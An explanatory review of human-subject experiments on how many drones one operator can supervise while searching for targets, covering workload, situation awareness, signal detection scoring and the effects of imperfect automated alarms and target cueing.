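# How many drones can one operator manage while identifying targets? The human-subject experiments

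## What the experiments ask operators to do and how performance is measured

On the ground, one person may steer an unmanned aerial vehicle, or drone, while another points its camera and others study the pictures. Since about 2000, researchers have studied whether one person can do all this for several aircraft at once. They seat volunteers, pilots or military operators at a simulated control station, give them a number of drones and some targets to find, and track how well they do as the number of drones rises. The aim is to measure operator capacity, the largest number of vehicles one person can manage before performance falls below a stated standard. Published figures range from one vehicle to more than twelve, and they are hard to interpret without knowing what the operator had to do and how the researchers scored it.

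### Why armed forces want one operator for several aircraft

The Predator and the Shadow, two drones that US forces used heavily in the 2000s, each needed a crew of two. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) describes a growing effort to reverse that ratio, so that one operator controls several drones and fewer people are needed.

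US Air Force patrols by Predators and larger Reapers grew from 5 in 2004 to 38 in 2009, which increased the need for pilots. *Air Force Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Flight Plan 2009-2047* (Deptula, 2009) calculated how many pilots fifty Reaper patrols would need. At ten pilots per patrol, they would need 500, plus 70 for aircraft flying to or from a patrol, for a total of 570. If one pilot could fly up to four aircraft, the total would drop to 250. Each control station would handle two patrols and one aircraft in transit, and keep the rest of its capacity for surges. Automating half of the patrols as well would reduce the total to 150.

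Deptula's slides dated the 250-pilot stage to 2012. In December 2023, a pilot and a sensor operator from US Air Force Special Operations Command flew three Reapers at once for about 30 minutes, moving their orbits, climbing and descending. Air & Space Forces Magazine called this a major step in the command's preparations for a possible war against a comparably strong opponent. Reapers still normally had one crew per aircraft, according to DVIDS's *Understanding AFSOC's Adaptive Airborne Enterprise*, a military press release of January 2024. Lieutenant General Tony Bauernfeind, the head of the command, said keeping a single Reaper on station takes more than 150 people, only some of them pilots.

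The war in Ukraine has added another motive. In RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms* (2026), guest contributor Richard Drake argues that human attention has become the bottleneck because cheap drones are now so numerous and most still need their own operator. Training each operator takes three or four weeks, which is manageable for a hundred drones but much less so for thousands.

### Three jobs, one inside another

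Cummings and colleagues describe drone control as three nested loops. In the innermost loop, a person or an autopilot keeps the aircraft in stable flight from second to second. The next loop is navigation, which includes reaching waypoints, arriving over targets on time, and avoiding threats and no-fly zones. The outermost loop is managing the mission and the payload (the camera, other sensors or weapons), where someone has to judge what the images show and decide how to respond. The operator also monitors the health of the aircraft's systems throughout, but gives this the lowest priority when busy.

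The order matters because problems with one task affect the tasks after it. A drone that has crashed, for example, can't identify targets. An operator who has to fly by hand must therefore put flying first and give the route and the camera whatever attention remains. Cummings and colleagues link numerous Predator crashes to operators who did not follow this order.

Automation can take over any of the loops, and the operator's load depends heavily on which ones it handles. If three drones follow preplanned routes on autopilot, the operator has three video feeds to watch. Without automated route planning, the operator must also keep revising three routes. In every multi-vehicle study that Cummings and colleagues reviewed, the innermost loop ran automatically, though the researchers did not discuss it. So when one of those studies reports that a person controlled eight drones, that person was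 exercising supervisory control, which means setting goals, monitoring, and occasionally intervening while automation did the continuous flying. Drake gives "orbit and search this area" and "investigate this track" as examples of the commands such an operator issues.

In the outer loops, software can also propose decisions, such as a new route or the next target to strike. There are two common ways to divide authority between the software and the operator. Under management by consent, the software proposes an action and waits for the operator's approval. Under management by exception, it acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a set time. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army, reproduces a ten-step scale from fully manual to fully autonomous operation, with management by consent at step five and management by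 exception at step six.

Under management by consent, the operator spends time on every proposal, including the correct ones, so the work grows as drones are added. Under management by exception, a good proposal may take none of the operator's time, but a bad one goes through if the operator is looking elsewhere. Airline pilots seem to feel this tension. In a survey that Chen and colleagues cite, most preferred consent in normal conditions and exception when time was short and the workload high.

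The second arrangement risks automation bias, the habit of accepting the software's answer without checking it. Cummings and colleagues point to the US Army's Patriot missile batteries in the Iraq war, which used management by exception. Operators had about 15 seconds to veto an engagement, their displays were confusing and often wrong, and they had too little training. The batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people.

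### Scoring the search for targets

Military engineers divide finding a target into steps of increasing difficulty. *Acquisition Level Definitions and Observables for Human Targets, Urban Operations* (Self, Miller and Dixon, 2005) sets out revised definitions for the US Army. Detection means only that something in view makes the observer look closer, for instance by zooming in. Classification puts the object into a broad class, such as tracked vehicle, wheeled vehicle or human. Recognition narrows that to a category, such as a tank rather than a personnel carrier, and identification to a model, such as an M1A2 rather than a T80. For a person on foot, identification means telling a rifle from a rake, or a handgun from a cell phone, well enough to judge whether the person is armed or potentially a combatant. None of these steps includes confirming allegiance, which the older definitions, from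 about 1992, counted as part of identification. The meaning of "identification" can therefore depend on when the term was used.

Operators in drone experiments are usually told in advance what to look for, so three terms are enough to describe the task. Detection is noticing that something is there, classification is saying what kind of thing it is, and identification is deciding whether it is the target. Identification is normally the hardest, so an operator may be able to manage fewer drones when picking out one particular vehicle than when spotting vehicles in general.

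Researchers score the answers by counting hits (targets that the operator reports as targets) and false alarms (non-targets that the operator reports as targets). Suppose the cameras pass over 200 vehicles, of which 20 are targets. The prevalence, meaning the share of inspected objects that are targets, is 10 percent. An operator who reports 18 of the 20 targets and 18 of the 180 harmless vehicles has a hit rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. Half of the operator's 36 reports are still wrong, because harmless vehicles are so much more common than targets.

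Neither rate is any use alone. An operator who reports everything has a perfect hit rate, and an operator who reports nothing never raises a false alarm. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such judgments, combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into the matching position on a standard bell curve. The operator above scores 1.28 − (−1.28) = 2.56. An operator with 70 percent hits and 2 percent false alarms scores 0.52 − (−2.05), or about 2.58. The second operator tells targets from non-targets about as well but wants more evidence before reporting one. If hits drop from 90 to 70 percent when researchers add drones, operators may be seeing less or may want more evidence before reporting a target, and researchers need the false alarm rate to tell which.

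Many experiments add automatic target cueing, which is software that marks possible targets on the display for the operator to check. Designers can lower the software's alert threshold so that it misses fewer targets, but it then raises more false alarms. In the research that Chen and colleagues review, frequent false alarms tended to make people disregard the alerts, while frequent misses tended to make them watch the raw pictures themselves and do worse on their other tasks. One analysis of many such studies, by Wickens and Dixon, found that automation with a reliability below 0.70 was worse than no automation.

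### Measuring how busy and how aware the operator is

Utilization, also called percent busy time, is the share of mission time in which the operator is busy with a task:

utilization = busy time ÷ mission time

Utilization is the share of a mission during which the operator is busy, so an operator who is busy for 21 minutes of a 30-minute mission has a utilization of 70 percent. Performance is often said to fall above that level, which is unrelated to the 0.70 reliability of cueing software. If each drone needs three minutes of attention per half hour, seven drones produce 70 percent utilization, and ten would take up all of the operator's time.

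On paper, then, ten drones fit, but in practice queues form with well under ten because several drones can need the operator at once. When two drones need a decision at the same moment and each decision takes 40 seconds, one of them waits 40 seconds for the operator. Researchers call this delay waiting time. It depends a good deal on operational tempo, which is how often events demand a decision. Two missions can have the same 21 busy minutes and very different waits if the work comes evenly in one and in bursts in the other. Utilization depends on what the researchers count as busy. An operator who watches a video feed without touching anything may be logged as idle.

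For workload as people feel it, the usual instrument is the NASA-TLX, or Task Load Index, a questionnaire from the US space agency. Participants rate a task from 0 to 100 on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), their own performance, effort and frustration. In the original procedure, which NASA set out in a manual for the computerized version, they also go through all 15 possible pairs of scales and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times a scale wins, from 0 to 5, becomes its weight:

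overall score = (sum of each rating × its weight) ÷ 15

If a participant picks mental demand in all five of its pairings, that rating makes up a third of the workload score. Many researchers skip the pairings and average the six ratings instead. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (Pahr and Di Bartolomeo, 2025) tested both versions online. Among the seven people who finished the full procedure, the plain average was 51.8 and the weighted score was 65.3. The sample is small, but a 13.5-point gap from the scoring rule alone is a good reason not to compare workload scores between experiments that calculated them differently.

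Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. These are the three levels in a model by the engineer Mica Endsley, which *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) recommends to military testers. For a drone operator, the first level might be seeing that one aircraft is low on fuel, the second realizing that it cannot both finish its search and get home, and the third foreseeing that a target will go unwatched in ten minutes.

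The most direct way to measure situation awareness is to stop the simulation without warning, hide the displays and ask questions, as in Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness in a flight simulator*, for example, froze the flight at six points and asked each participant 38 questions. Participants had to turn away from the instruments to answer. Another method, SPAM, leaves the simulation running. The operator gets a signal that a question is waiting and answers it during a lull, and the researchers time the correct answers. Asking people to rate their own awareness is much easier, but Green and colleagues warn that such ratings may not capture it fully or accurately. They also warn against inferring awareness from good results. An operator who approves every proposal from excellent software will score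 well but may have little idea what the drones are doing.

### How a typical experiment runs

The participant sits at a desk with a map of the drones, one or more windows for the sensor pictures, and a panel for messages and proposals. After training and practice, the participant completes several scripted missions. The researchers have placed the targets, so they know the right answers and can log each hit, miss, false alarm and delay. Many experiments add a side task, such as answering messages, because slow replies are a sign that the main job has used up the operator's attention. The researchers change one or two things from mission to mission, typically the number of drones, and keep the rest the same.

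Ruff, Narayanan and Draper published a typical experiment in 2002, which Chen and colleagues summarize. The researchers varied the number of drones (one, two or four), the kind of control (manual, by consent or by exception) and the reliability of the decision aid (perfect, or right 95 percent of the time). They measured workload, trust and situation awareness, and scored the missions partly by efficiency, meaning targets destroyed divided by missiles fired. But Cummings and colleagues complained in 2007 that the studies they reviewed generally lacked measurable standards. Researchers had mostly relied on expert observation to judge whether performance was acceptable, so the resulting capacity figures depended on the observers' opinions.

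In a within-subjects design, each participant works under every condition, so researchers can compare a person's results with four drones to the same person's results with two. This mostly cancels out the large differences in skill between people. It also requires fewer participants, since twelve people who each fly three conditions supply 36 missions. But people learn and tire. If everyone flew two drones first and four second, practice could hide the harm done by the extra drones, or fatigue could exaggerate it, so researchers vary the order from person to person.

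A between-subjects design gives each condition to a separate group. Nothing carries over from one condition to the next, but the groups may differ by chance, and making that unlikely takes far more people. Of the twenty people who finished Pahr and Di Bartolomeo's questionnaires, for example, ten had the short version, seven had the long one, and three had a compromise between the two, which was too few to include in the main comparison.

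## Pilots flying one or two drones while searching for targets

In the early 2000s, the US Army planned to have one soldier both steer a drone and work its camera, and then to give that soldier several vehicles. Psychologists at the University of Illinois, working under an Army contract, tested how much of that a single pilot could do. Wickens, Dixon and Chang (2003), in *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment*, reported on 36 aviation students who flew simulated missions with one drone and with two. The journal *Human Factors* published the experiment in 2005, with Dixon as lead author. All the students held at least a private pilot's license. (The report's abstract counts 24 pilots, but its methods section and its statistics both fit 36.)

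### Three jobs for each drone

Each drone had its own monitor, joystick and keypad. The drones flew at a fixed 70 knots and 6,000 feet, so the pilot only had to steer, by twisting the joystick. A mission had ten legs of five to eight minutes each.

The main job was navigation. At the start of a leg, a message gave the coordinates of a "command target" and a question about it, such as how many tanks stood beside the building there. The message disappeared after 15 seconds, though the pilot could call it up again. On arrival, the pilot put the drone into a circling pattern, zoomed in and answered the question aloud.

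While flying each leg, the pilot had to search for one camouflaged bunker, which was hard to see without looking straight at it. A pilot who spotted it had to circle, zoom in, and report which weapons stood to its north, south, east or west. The task combined detection with a good deal of classification and some awkward spatial reasoning.

The pilot also watched four gauges that showed the health of onboard systems. Now and then a gauge drifted into its red zone and stayed there for about 30 seconds. The pilot then had to press a button, name the failed system and type in the drone's position.

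Each of three groups of twelve pilots flew under a different condition. Every pilot flew one mission with a single drone and one with two. The baseline group steered by hand and read everything from the screen. The auditory group also steered by hand, but the computer spoke the instructions and sounded an alarm when a gauge failed. The autopilot group typed in the coordinates, and the drone flew straight there.

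### What the second drone cost

| Measure | One drone: baseline | One: auditory | One: autopilot | Two drones: baseline | Two: auditory | Two: autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation error (meters) | 2,785 | 2,775 | 0 | 2,796 | 2,766 | 0 |
| Command-target reports correct | 86% | 86% | 89% | 92% | 78% | 88% |
| Hidden bunkers detected | 57% | 45% | 92% | 40% | 28% | 79% |
| Gauge failures detected | 85% | 92% | 93% | 73% | 98% | 83% |
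| Time to notice a failure (seconds) | 7.2 | 3.6 | 8.3 | 10.9 | 3.9 | 11.2 |

Pilots steered two drones as accurately as one, and reported on command targets about as quickly and accurately. However, they asked to see or hear their instructions again significantly more often with two drones. The report's table seems to mix units, but if the two-drone figure is a total for ten legs, requests in the baseline condition rose from about 2.9 to 4.2 per leg.

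When pilots flew two drones instead of one, bunker detection fell by 17 percentage points in the baseline and auditory conditions and by 13 with the autopilot. The differences between these drops were small enough to be due to chance. The autopilot still raised detection enough that pilots with two self-steering drones found a larger share of the bunkers than pilots steering one by hand.

Part of that advantage arose because hand-flown drones strayed from the route, so some bunkers never appeared on camera. Among the bunkers that did appear, baseline pilots spotted 76 percent with one drone and 52 percent with two, while autopilot pilots spotted 92 and 79 percent. Adding the second drone therefore lowered the detection rate by 24 percentage points with manual steering and 13 with the autopilot.

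Pilots may have found more targets with two drones, even though they found a smaller percentage of them. If each drone flew its own ten legs, a baseline pilot found about 6 of 10 bunkers with one drone and about 8 of 20 with two. A commander who wants as many finds as possible would then prefer two drones, while one who needs to know that a particular road is clear would prefer one. The researchers gave no false-alarm rate for the search, so the second drone's effect on the pilots' sensitivity is unknown.

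The auditory alarm almost completely removed the loss for the gauges. Without the alarm, pilots with two drones took about three seconds longer to notice a failure, whether or not they had the autopilot. Wickens and colleagues suggest that pilots were switching their gaze between the two monitors roughly every three seconds.

The Illinois researchers gave "only a very qualified 'yes'" to whether one person can control two drones. Operators completed the basic mission but searched less well, even though the aids worked essentially perfectly. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, the 2007 review by Cummings and colleagues, similarly concluded from this work that one operator might fully control two drones if the automation is reliable.

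### Three theories of divided attention

The experiment also tested why flying a second drone should worsen performance. According to single channel theory, people attend to one task at a time, so doing two tasks together takes at least as long as doing them one after the other. If a second task arrives while the pilot is busy, it has to wait, and each second earlier it arrives adds a second to its wait. Two drones also take up twice as much time as one, so the strict form of the theory predicts that losses will double.

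Single resource theory replaces the queue of single channel theory with a limited pool of mental effort that several tasks can share. Performance falls when the tasks together demand more effort than the pool holds, so hard tasks interfere with each other more than easy ones. Suppose a pilot needs 20 seconds to adjust a throttle and 10 seconds to bank. Single channel theory predicts 30 seconds for both, but if the throttle takes almost no thought, a shared pool lets the pilot finish both in about 20. In the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's version, people can mobilize more effort as demand grows, but the increase gradually falls short of what the tasks require.

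Multiple resource theory, which Wickens helped develop, holds that seeing and hearing draw on partly separate mental resources, as do spatial and verbal thinking, and perceiving and responding. Two visual tasks therefore interfere with each other more than a visual task and an auditory one do. Of the three theories, only this one predicts that moving an alert from the screen to a loudspeaker will help even if the task itself is no easier.

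To compare the theories, the researchers looked at moments when both drones needed something at once. Pilots usually took longer to finish both tasks than the two tasks would have taken separately in total, which suggests that switching between monitors took extra time. But with auditory alarms, pilots who were inspecting a target on one monitor and dealing with a gauge failure on the other finished both in less than the sum of the two times. They were overlapping the work, although there were too few such cases for a statistical test.

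The clearest test contradicted the strict queue, because the wait for the second task did not grow as that task arrived earlier (the correlation was 0.13). Losses also did not double with two drones. The researchers found that pilots finished the first task faster when the second arrived sooner, with a correlation of 0.68, and took this as a sign of extra effort. This is weak evidence, because they counted only pairs of tasks that overlapped. A second task that arrives late can overlap the first only if the first is long, so this selection produces a positive correlation even if nobody speeds up.

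To test single resource theory, the researchers scored each task's demand from 0 to 2 at each stage of processing, added the scores of tasks that ran together, and compared the totals with performance in the six combinations of aid and drone number. The correlation was 0.93 for bunker detection and 0.96 for repeated instructions, but only 0.49 for detecting gauge failures and 0.18 for detection time. The theory did badly on the two gauge measures, where it mattered whether pilots saw or heard the alert. Even the high correlations are based on six data points and on scores that the researchers assigned themselves.

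Multiple resource theory explained the gauge results, but it wrongly predicted that auditory alerts would also help pilots find bunkers. Pilots seem to have used the attention they saved to monitor the gauges. Wickens and colleagues concluded that a workable model needs parts of all three theories. A control station can deliver alarms by sound, but operators still have to search for camouflaged bunkers by eye, and each extra camera picture competes for their visual attention.

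Motivation also mattered. In an earlier single-drone experiment, *Workload Demands of Remotely Piloted Vehicle Supervision and Control* (Wickens and Dixon, 2002) found that auditory alarms did little for pilots who were busy inspecting a target, and who appeared to be locked onto it. For the 2003 experiment, the researchers offered prizes of $10 and $5 to the best two pilots in each group of six, and this fixation largely disappeared. They concluded that the earlier pilots had been choosing to ignore the alarms. The comparison is loose because it spans two experiments, but if a $10 prize can change how well people divide their attention, a capacity limit measured on unmotivated volunteers may be too low.

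### What happens when the aid makes mistakes

The alarms in the 2003 experiment never failed, but real ones do. Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways operators depend on alarms. Compliance means responding when an alert sounds, and reliance means not checking the raw data when there is no alert. False alarms should weaken compliance, and misses should weaken reliance.

Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tested this with 39 student pilots, an eye tracker and one drone. The jobs were the same as before, and each pilot faced ten gauge failures. One group had no alarm, another had a perfect alarm, and the other two had alarms that were 60 percent reliable by the researchers' count. One of these two alarms made three false alarms and one miss, and the other made three misses and one false alarm.

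When pilots had little else to do, every group caught every failure, and any alarm made them faster. When a failure occurred while they were inspecting a target, pilots with unreliable alarms did worse than those without an alarm. Pilots without an alarm caught 92 percent of failures and took 11.5 seconds. Those whose alarm tended to miss failures caught 58 percent and took 14.8 seconds, and those whose alarm tended to give false alarms caught 42 percent and took 23.3 seconds.

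Eye tracking showed that pilots with the false-alarm-prone system took 16 seconds on average to look at the gauges after an alert, compared with about 4 seconds for pilots with the other two alarms. Even after looking, they took extra time to check that the alert was real. Pilots with the miss-prone alarm looked promptly when it sounded, but during quiet periods they spent 18.6 percent of their viewing time on the gauges, compared with 13 percent for pilots with no alarm. That left less time for the camera picture, and they detected 61 percent of the bunkers, compared with 89 percent for pilots with no alarm. This difference was only marginally significant, with about ten pilots in each group.

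Three or four errors per pilot is not many, so Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, ran a more abstract task with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target centered while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Half of the 80 scored trials included a failure. Both imperfect aids were right on 48 of the 80 trials, or 60 percent. All 32 errors were false alarms for one aid and misses for the other.

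Students distinguished failures from normal readings with a d′ of 3.03 without an aid, 2.61 with the miss-prone aid, and 2.04 with the false-alarm-prone aid. Steering also got worse with the unreliable aids, even before any alert had sounded. So false alarms had weakened reliance as well as compliance, because students who had stopped believing the alerts also kept checking the gauge when no alert had sounded. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do more damage overall than misses.

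In *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006) had software look for military targets alongside the operator of a simulated drone. Dixon and colleagues describe an earlier report on a similar setup, in which false alarms disrupted the pilots' other work at least as much as misses did. Levinthal and Wickens then extended the research to operators with two and four drones, and Dixon and colleagues say the effects were similar. Operators who are given more drones will probably be given cueing software too, and many false alerts could use up the time the software was meant to save.

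False alarms are not always the worse error, however. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of cockpit traffic alerts, found that miss-prone systems hurt both accuracy and the pilots' other task, while a ratio of four false alarms to each miss helped both. The harm from a false alarm probably depends on how long it takes to check. A pilot may be able to check a traffic alert with a glance at the display, while an operator who has to circle and zoom in on each suspected target loses minutes.

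Wickens and Dixon's 0.70 reliability threshold comes from a 2007 synthesis of similar results, in which aids helped less as their reliability fell. The aids in the Illinois experiments that were 60 percent reliable fell below the threshold, and their results fit it, at least when pilots were busy.

This is different from 70 percent utilization. An operator could be busy 40 percent of the time with an aid that is right 95 percent of the time, or the other way around.

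The 0.70 figure can also mislead when targets are rare. In the student experiment, half the trials contained a failure. If only 10 percent of the objects in a search are targets, software that never raises an alert is right 90 percent of the time, which exceeds the threshold even though the software is useless. A buyer of target-cueing software needs its hit rate and false-alarm rate at a realistic prevalence of targets, because a single reliability percentage doesn't separate missed targets from false alarms.

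### Drones supervised from the pilot's own aircraft

The Illinois pilots sat at ground stations. Armed forces also expect pilots in the air to direct drones that fly with them, an arrangement called manned-unmanned teaming. These pilots must also manage a cockpit.

Singh, Chanel and Roy (2021), in *Mental Workload Estimation Based on Physiological Features for Pilot-UAV Teaming Applications*, put 14 volunteers in a simulated search-and-rescue mission. The volunteers flew an aircraft on headings given by air traffic control and kept out of restricted zones. Every 21 to 24 seconds, one of three drones sent them nine grayscale images, and they had to say whether any showed a person. They also had to remember radio channels for the drones. They were told to prioritize the image requests and the restricted zones, then the headings, then the channels.

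The researchers made the mission harder by moving the restricted zones closer, sharpening the turns and adding channels to remember, while keeping the number of drones at three. Singh and colleagues report that in the harder missions, the volunteers' flying and memory scores dropped significantly and they rated their workload higher, but the accuracy of their image answers did not drop significantly. This resembles the Illinois results, where pilots protected the jobs they considered most important and let the others slip. Here, though, the volunteers put identification ahead of flying, which would be a poor trade-off in a real aircraft.

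The team also tried to detect overload from brain activity, heart rate and eye movements. When they mixed each person's data from the whole session before splitting it into training and test sets, the software distinguished hard missions from easy ones with up to 75 percent accuracy. A real cockpit system would have to learn from a pilot's earlier missions and work on later ones. When the team tested the software that way, its best accuracy was about 60 percent, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. That is not accurate enough to decide when to take a drone away from a pilot.

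Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, increased the number of drones from one to seven. Five professional military helicopter pilots, averaging 2,265 flight hours, sat in an attack-helicopter simulator and used touchscreens to send drones to fly somewhere, scout or attack. For some tasks, they also examined a target and judged whether it was friendly or hostile. From time to time, the pilots were told to look at a particular drone on the map, and an eye tracker recorded how long they took to find it.

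The median time was 0.48 seconds with two drones, 0.80 with three, 0.54 with four, 0.75 with six and 0.67 with seven. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the time with four drones was close to the time with two, so the data hardly support the researchers' conclusion that pilots keep track of far fewer drones than the five to seven they had expected. The number of drones also rose during the session, so practice may have hidden some of the harm from adding drones. The test measured only whether pilots knew where their drones were, and they did not have to fly the helicopter while taking it.

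## Watching one, two and four drone videos at once

The student pilots in Illinois and the helicopter pilots had other work besides searching for targets. Between 2006 and 2009, the US Air Force Research Laboratory ran experiments that removed most of it. *Target Acquisition Involving Multiple Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Carretta, Patzek and colleagues, 2009) describes three experiments in which staff at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio watched one, two or four drone videos and looked for targets, with no aircraft to steer and no gauges to check. (In a fourth experiment, operators assigned munitions to targets.) These results probably overstate how much video a working operator could search by eye, because someone who also has to manage the drones will have less attention for the videos.

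The drones were micro air vehicles, small aircraft with a nose camera that points forward and down. The real ones flew at about 22 knots and 150 to 175 feet, far lower and slower than the simulated drones in Illinois. Even at that speed, many objects crossed the picture in two or three seconds.

### One-minute clips of real footage

In the first experiment, 24 civilian and military staff searched one-minute clips of real footage for targets. The clips showed flat, open country with roads, trees, buildings, tanks and other vehicles, a Scud missile launcher and an anti-aircraft missile site. One monitor showed up to four clips at once, each in its own quarter of the screen, and a second monitor showed photographs resembling the possible targets. Operators who saw a target clicked anywhere on that clip and later rated their confidence from 1 to 5. As a side task, they counted all the man-made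 objects they saw.

Each operator watched eight one-minute presentations with one clip, eight with two and eight with four, in random order. Only half of the 24 presentations contained a target, and the operators did not know this.

Operators found about 75 percent of the targets whether they watched one, two or four clips. The average number of false alarms rose from 1.37 to 2.16 to 4.83, and average confidence fell from 3.80 to 3.51 to 3.41.

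False alarms appear to have risen roughly in proportion to the amount of footage. Eight presentations of one clip contain 8 minutes of footage, and eight presentations of four clips contain 32 minutes. If the averages are totals for each set of eight, as they appear to be, operators made about 0.17 false alarms per minute of footage with one clip, 0.14 with two and 0.15 with four. *Multi-Aircraft Video* (Plantz, Warfield and colleagues, 2008) summarizes the experiment as showing that people became more likely to make false alarms as the number of videos grew. The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that operators misjudged objects at about the same rate but had up to four times as much footage to watch.

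The false alarms still matter to whoever receives the reports. A presentation contained at most one target, however many clips it had, so extra clips gave operators more chances to be wrong without adding targets. If the 12 targets were spread evenly, each operator saw four at each level and found about three. With one clip, 69 percent of the reports would then be right (three correct and 1.37 false). With four clips, only 38 percent would be right (three correct and 4.83 false).

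The steady hit rate is also weaker evidence than it seems. With 24 people and four targets each, there were only 96 chances to score a hit at each level, so a drop of less than about 12 percentage points could easily go unnoticed. Operators could also score a hit by clicking on the right clip for the wrong reason, since they did not have to point at the target itself. Carretta and colleagues give no results for the counting task, so the extra clips may have made operators worse at it.

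The pictures were also coarse. After the search, the same people rated still images and short clips of various targets on a civilian scale from 0 to 9. The stills averaged 3.89 and the clips 4.51. A viewer can tell a barn from a silo at level 4 but needs level 6 to tell a sedan from a station wagon.

Carretta and colleagues were surprised that extra videos had not reduced the hit rate. They suspected the clips were too short and contained too few targets and too few objects that could be mistaken for them, so they made the second experiment longer and much more crowded.

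### Ten targets among 250 parked vehicles

The second experiment used computer-generated video. Each simulated drone followed roads lined with 250 parked civilian vehicles, including ten targets, which were sport-utility vehicles with their tailgates open. Eighteen staff searched one, two and four videos at once, in an order that varied from person to person. Each video lasted five minutes. After a practice session, they completed two recorded trials of each condition.

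The hit rate fell from 97.5 percent with one video to 96.0 percent with two and 90.8 percent with four, a statistically significant drop. False alarms were rare regardless of the number of videos. Workload scores on the NASA-TLX questionnaire rose about fivefold. The numbers of targets found and missed in the table are calculated from the hit rates.

| Videos watched | Targets shown | Hit rate | Targets found | Targets missed | Workload (0 to 100) |
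|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 97.5% | 9.75 | 0.25 | 10.8 |
| 2 | 20 | 96.0% | 19.2 | 0.8 | 22.6 |
| 4 | 40 | 90.8% | 36.3 | 3.7 | 56.3 |

An operator watching four videos instead of one found nearly four times as many targets but missed about fifteen times as many. Both figures reflect a 7-point drop in hit rate. With four videos instead of two, there were 20 more targets, and the operator found about 17 more, or about 86 percent of the increase.

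It is fairer to judge the loss against the number of operators saved. Four operators with one video each would have found 39 of the 40 targets, and one operator with four videos found about 36, a difference of fewer than three. That loss is well worth accepting if the task is to estimate how many such vehicles are in a town, but perhaps not if each one might hold a bomb.

Operator capacity in this experiment also depends on the standard. The limit is two videos if operators must find 95 percent of the targets, and at least four, the most tested, if 90 percent is enough. A limit based on workload would be different again, because workload had already doubled with two videos, while the hit rate had fallen by only 1.5 points.

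The Illinois pilots' search got worse by far more when they went from one drone to two. This fits the idea that much of the decline came from the pilots' other jobs, but the targets were very different, so the gap does not measure how much flying hurt their search.

The task was also easier than real searches in several ways. In the simulation, the weather was clear, it was always noon, and the video had none of the interference that radio links cause. Targets were all of one type and stood beside roads, so operators knew where to look. With four videos, 200 vehicles crossed the screen each minute, too many to inspect one by one, so an open tailgate must have been fairly easy to spot at a glance. Targets also appeared every 7.5 seconds on average, far more often than in many real searches.

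### Why the cueing made no difference

The second experiment also tested automatic target cueing, in which software drew magenta corners around suspected targets. Six of the 18 operators had no cues. Another six had software that marked nine of the ten targets in each video and two of the 240 other vehicles. The last six had less accurate software that marked six targets and five other vehicles.

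Operators without cues found 95.2 percent of the targets on average, those with the worse cues 94.6 percent, and those with the better cues 94.4 percent. Workload did not differ significantly between the groups either.

Both kinds of software marked 11 vehicles per video, but 82 percent of the marks were correct for one and 55 percent for the other. The less accurate software classified 96 percent of the 250 vehicles correctly but missed 40 percent of the targets.

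Carretta and colleagues attribute the null result partly to unaided operators already finding nearly everything, which left little for cues to improve. They concede that they should have tested the difficulty more thoroughly beforehand. They also cite two Air Force studies from the 1990s, on infrared and radar images, in which cues made people more confident but no more accurate. The researchers in those studies concluded that cues would help most when targets were too hard to find unaided.

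Their other explanation is that operators had to look at a video to see its cue, the magenta corners, so they still had to scan all four videos. The researchers suggest using sounds or vibrations instead, which could direct an operator to the right video. The failure of sounds to improve the search in Illinois is not evidence against this idea, because those sounds were unrelated to the bunkers' locations.

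The groups were also too small to settle whether cueing helps. With six people in each group and hit rates that typically differed by about five points between people, cueing would have had to change the hit rate by roughly five or six points to be detectable. Operators without cues found 91.5 percent of the targets when they watched four videos, so even perfect cueing could have added only 8.5 points. The result gives reason to doubt that corner marks help much when people can already see the targets, but it doesn't extend to blurred or camouflaged targets, or to ten videos.

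### One real video against four

Plantz and colleagues describe the third experiment in full. It began because the laboratory wanted to let operators replay recent video, and fitting four live and four replay windows on one monitor meant making them smaller. Sixteen staff watched real five-minute videos, either one or four at a time, in large windows (5 by 6¾ inches) and small ones (half as wide and half as high). They had to click on each truck, van, sport-utility vehicle or shelter that matched a set of photographs, then call out its type and their confidence. This task was closer to identification than the click in the first experiment.

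Operators found 78 percent of the targets with one video and 68 percent with four. Average false alarms rose from 1.40 to 2.56, and workload from 43.4 to 54.8. With four videos, window size made no difference to the hit rate, which was 68.31 percent for both small and large windows. But operators made more false alarms with small windows (3.25) than with large ones (1.87), a statistically significant difference.

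Differences in the footage could explain the ten-point drop as easily as the number of videos, because the researchers used different videos in the two conditions. Two videos appeared only alone, and eight others appeared only in groups of four. Plantz and colleagues therefore declined to test the difference. The drop would otherwise look like the clearest evidence in the series that four videos are too many, because it comes from real footage and a demanding task.

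Each single video had 10 targets, which stayed on screen for an average of 3.12 seconds. The two groups of four videos had totals of only 14 and 15 targets, which stayed on screen for an average of 2.25 seconds. So in this experiment, unlike the second, quadrupling the video raised the number of targets an operator found only from about 8 to about 10.

False alarms nearly doubled while the amount of footage quadrupled, so operators made fewer of them per minute of footage. One would expect fewer hits and fewer false alarms if operators looked at less of each video, but also if the group footage contained fewer things that resembled targets. The experiment's design cannot separate these two explanations.

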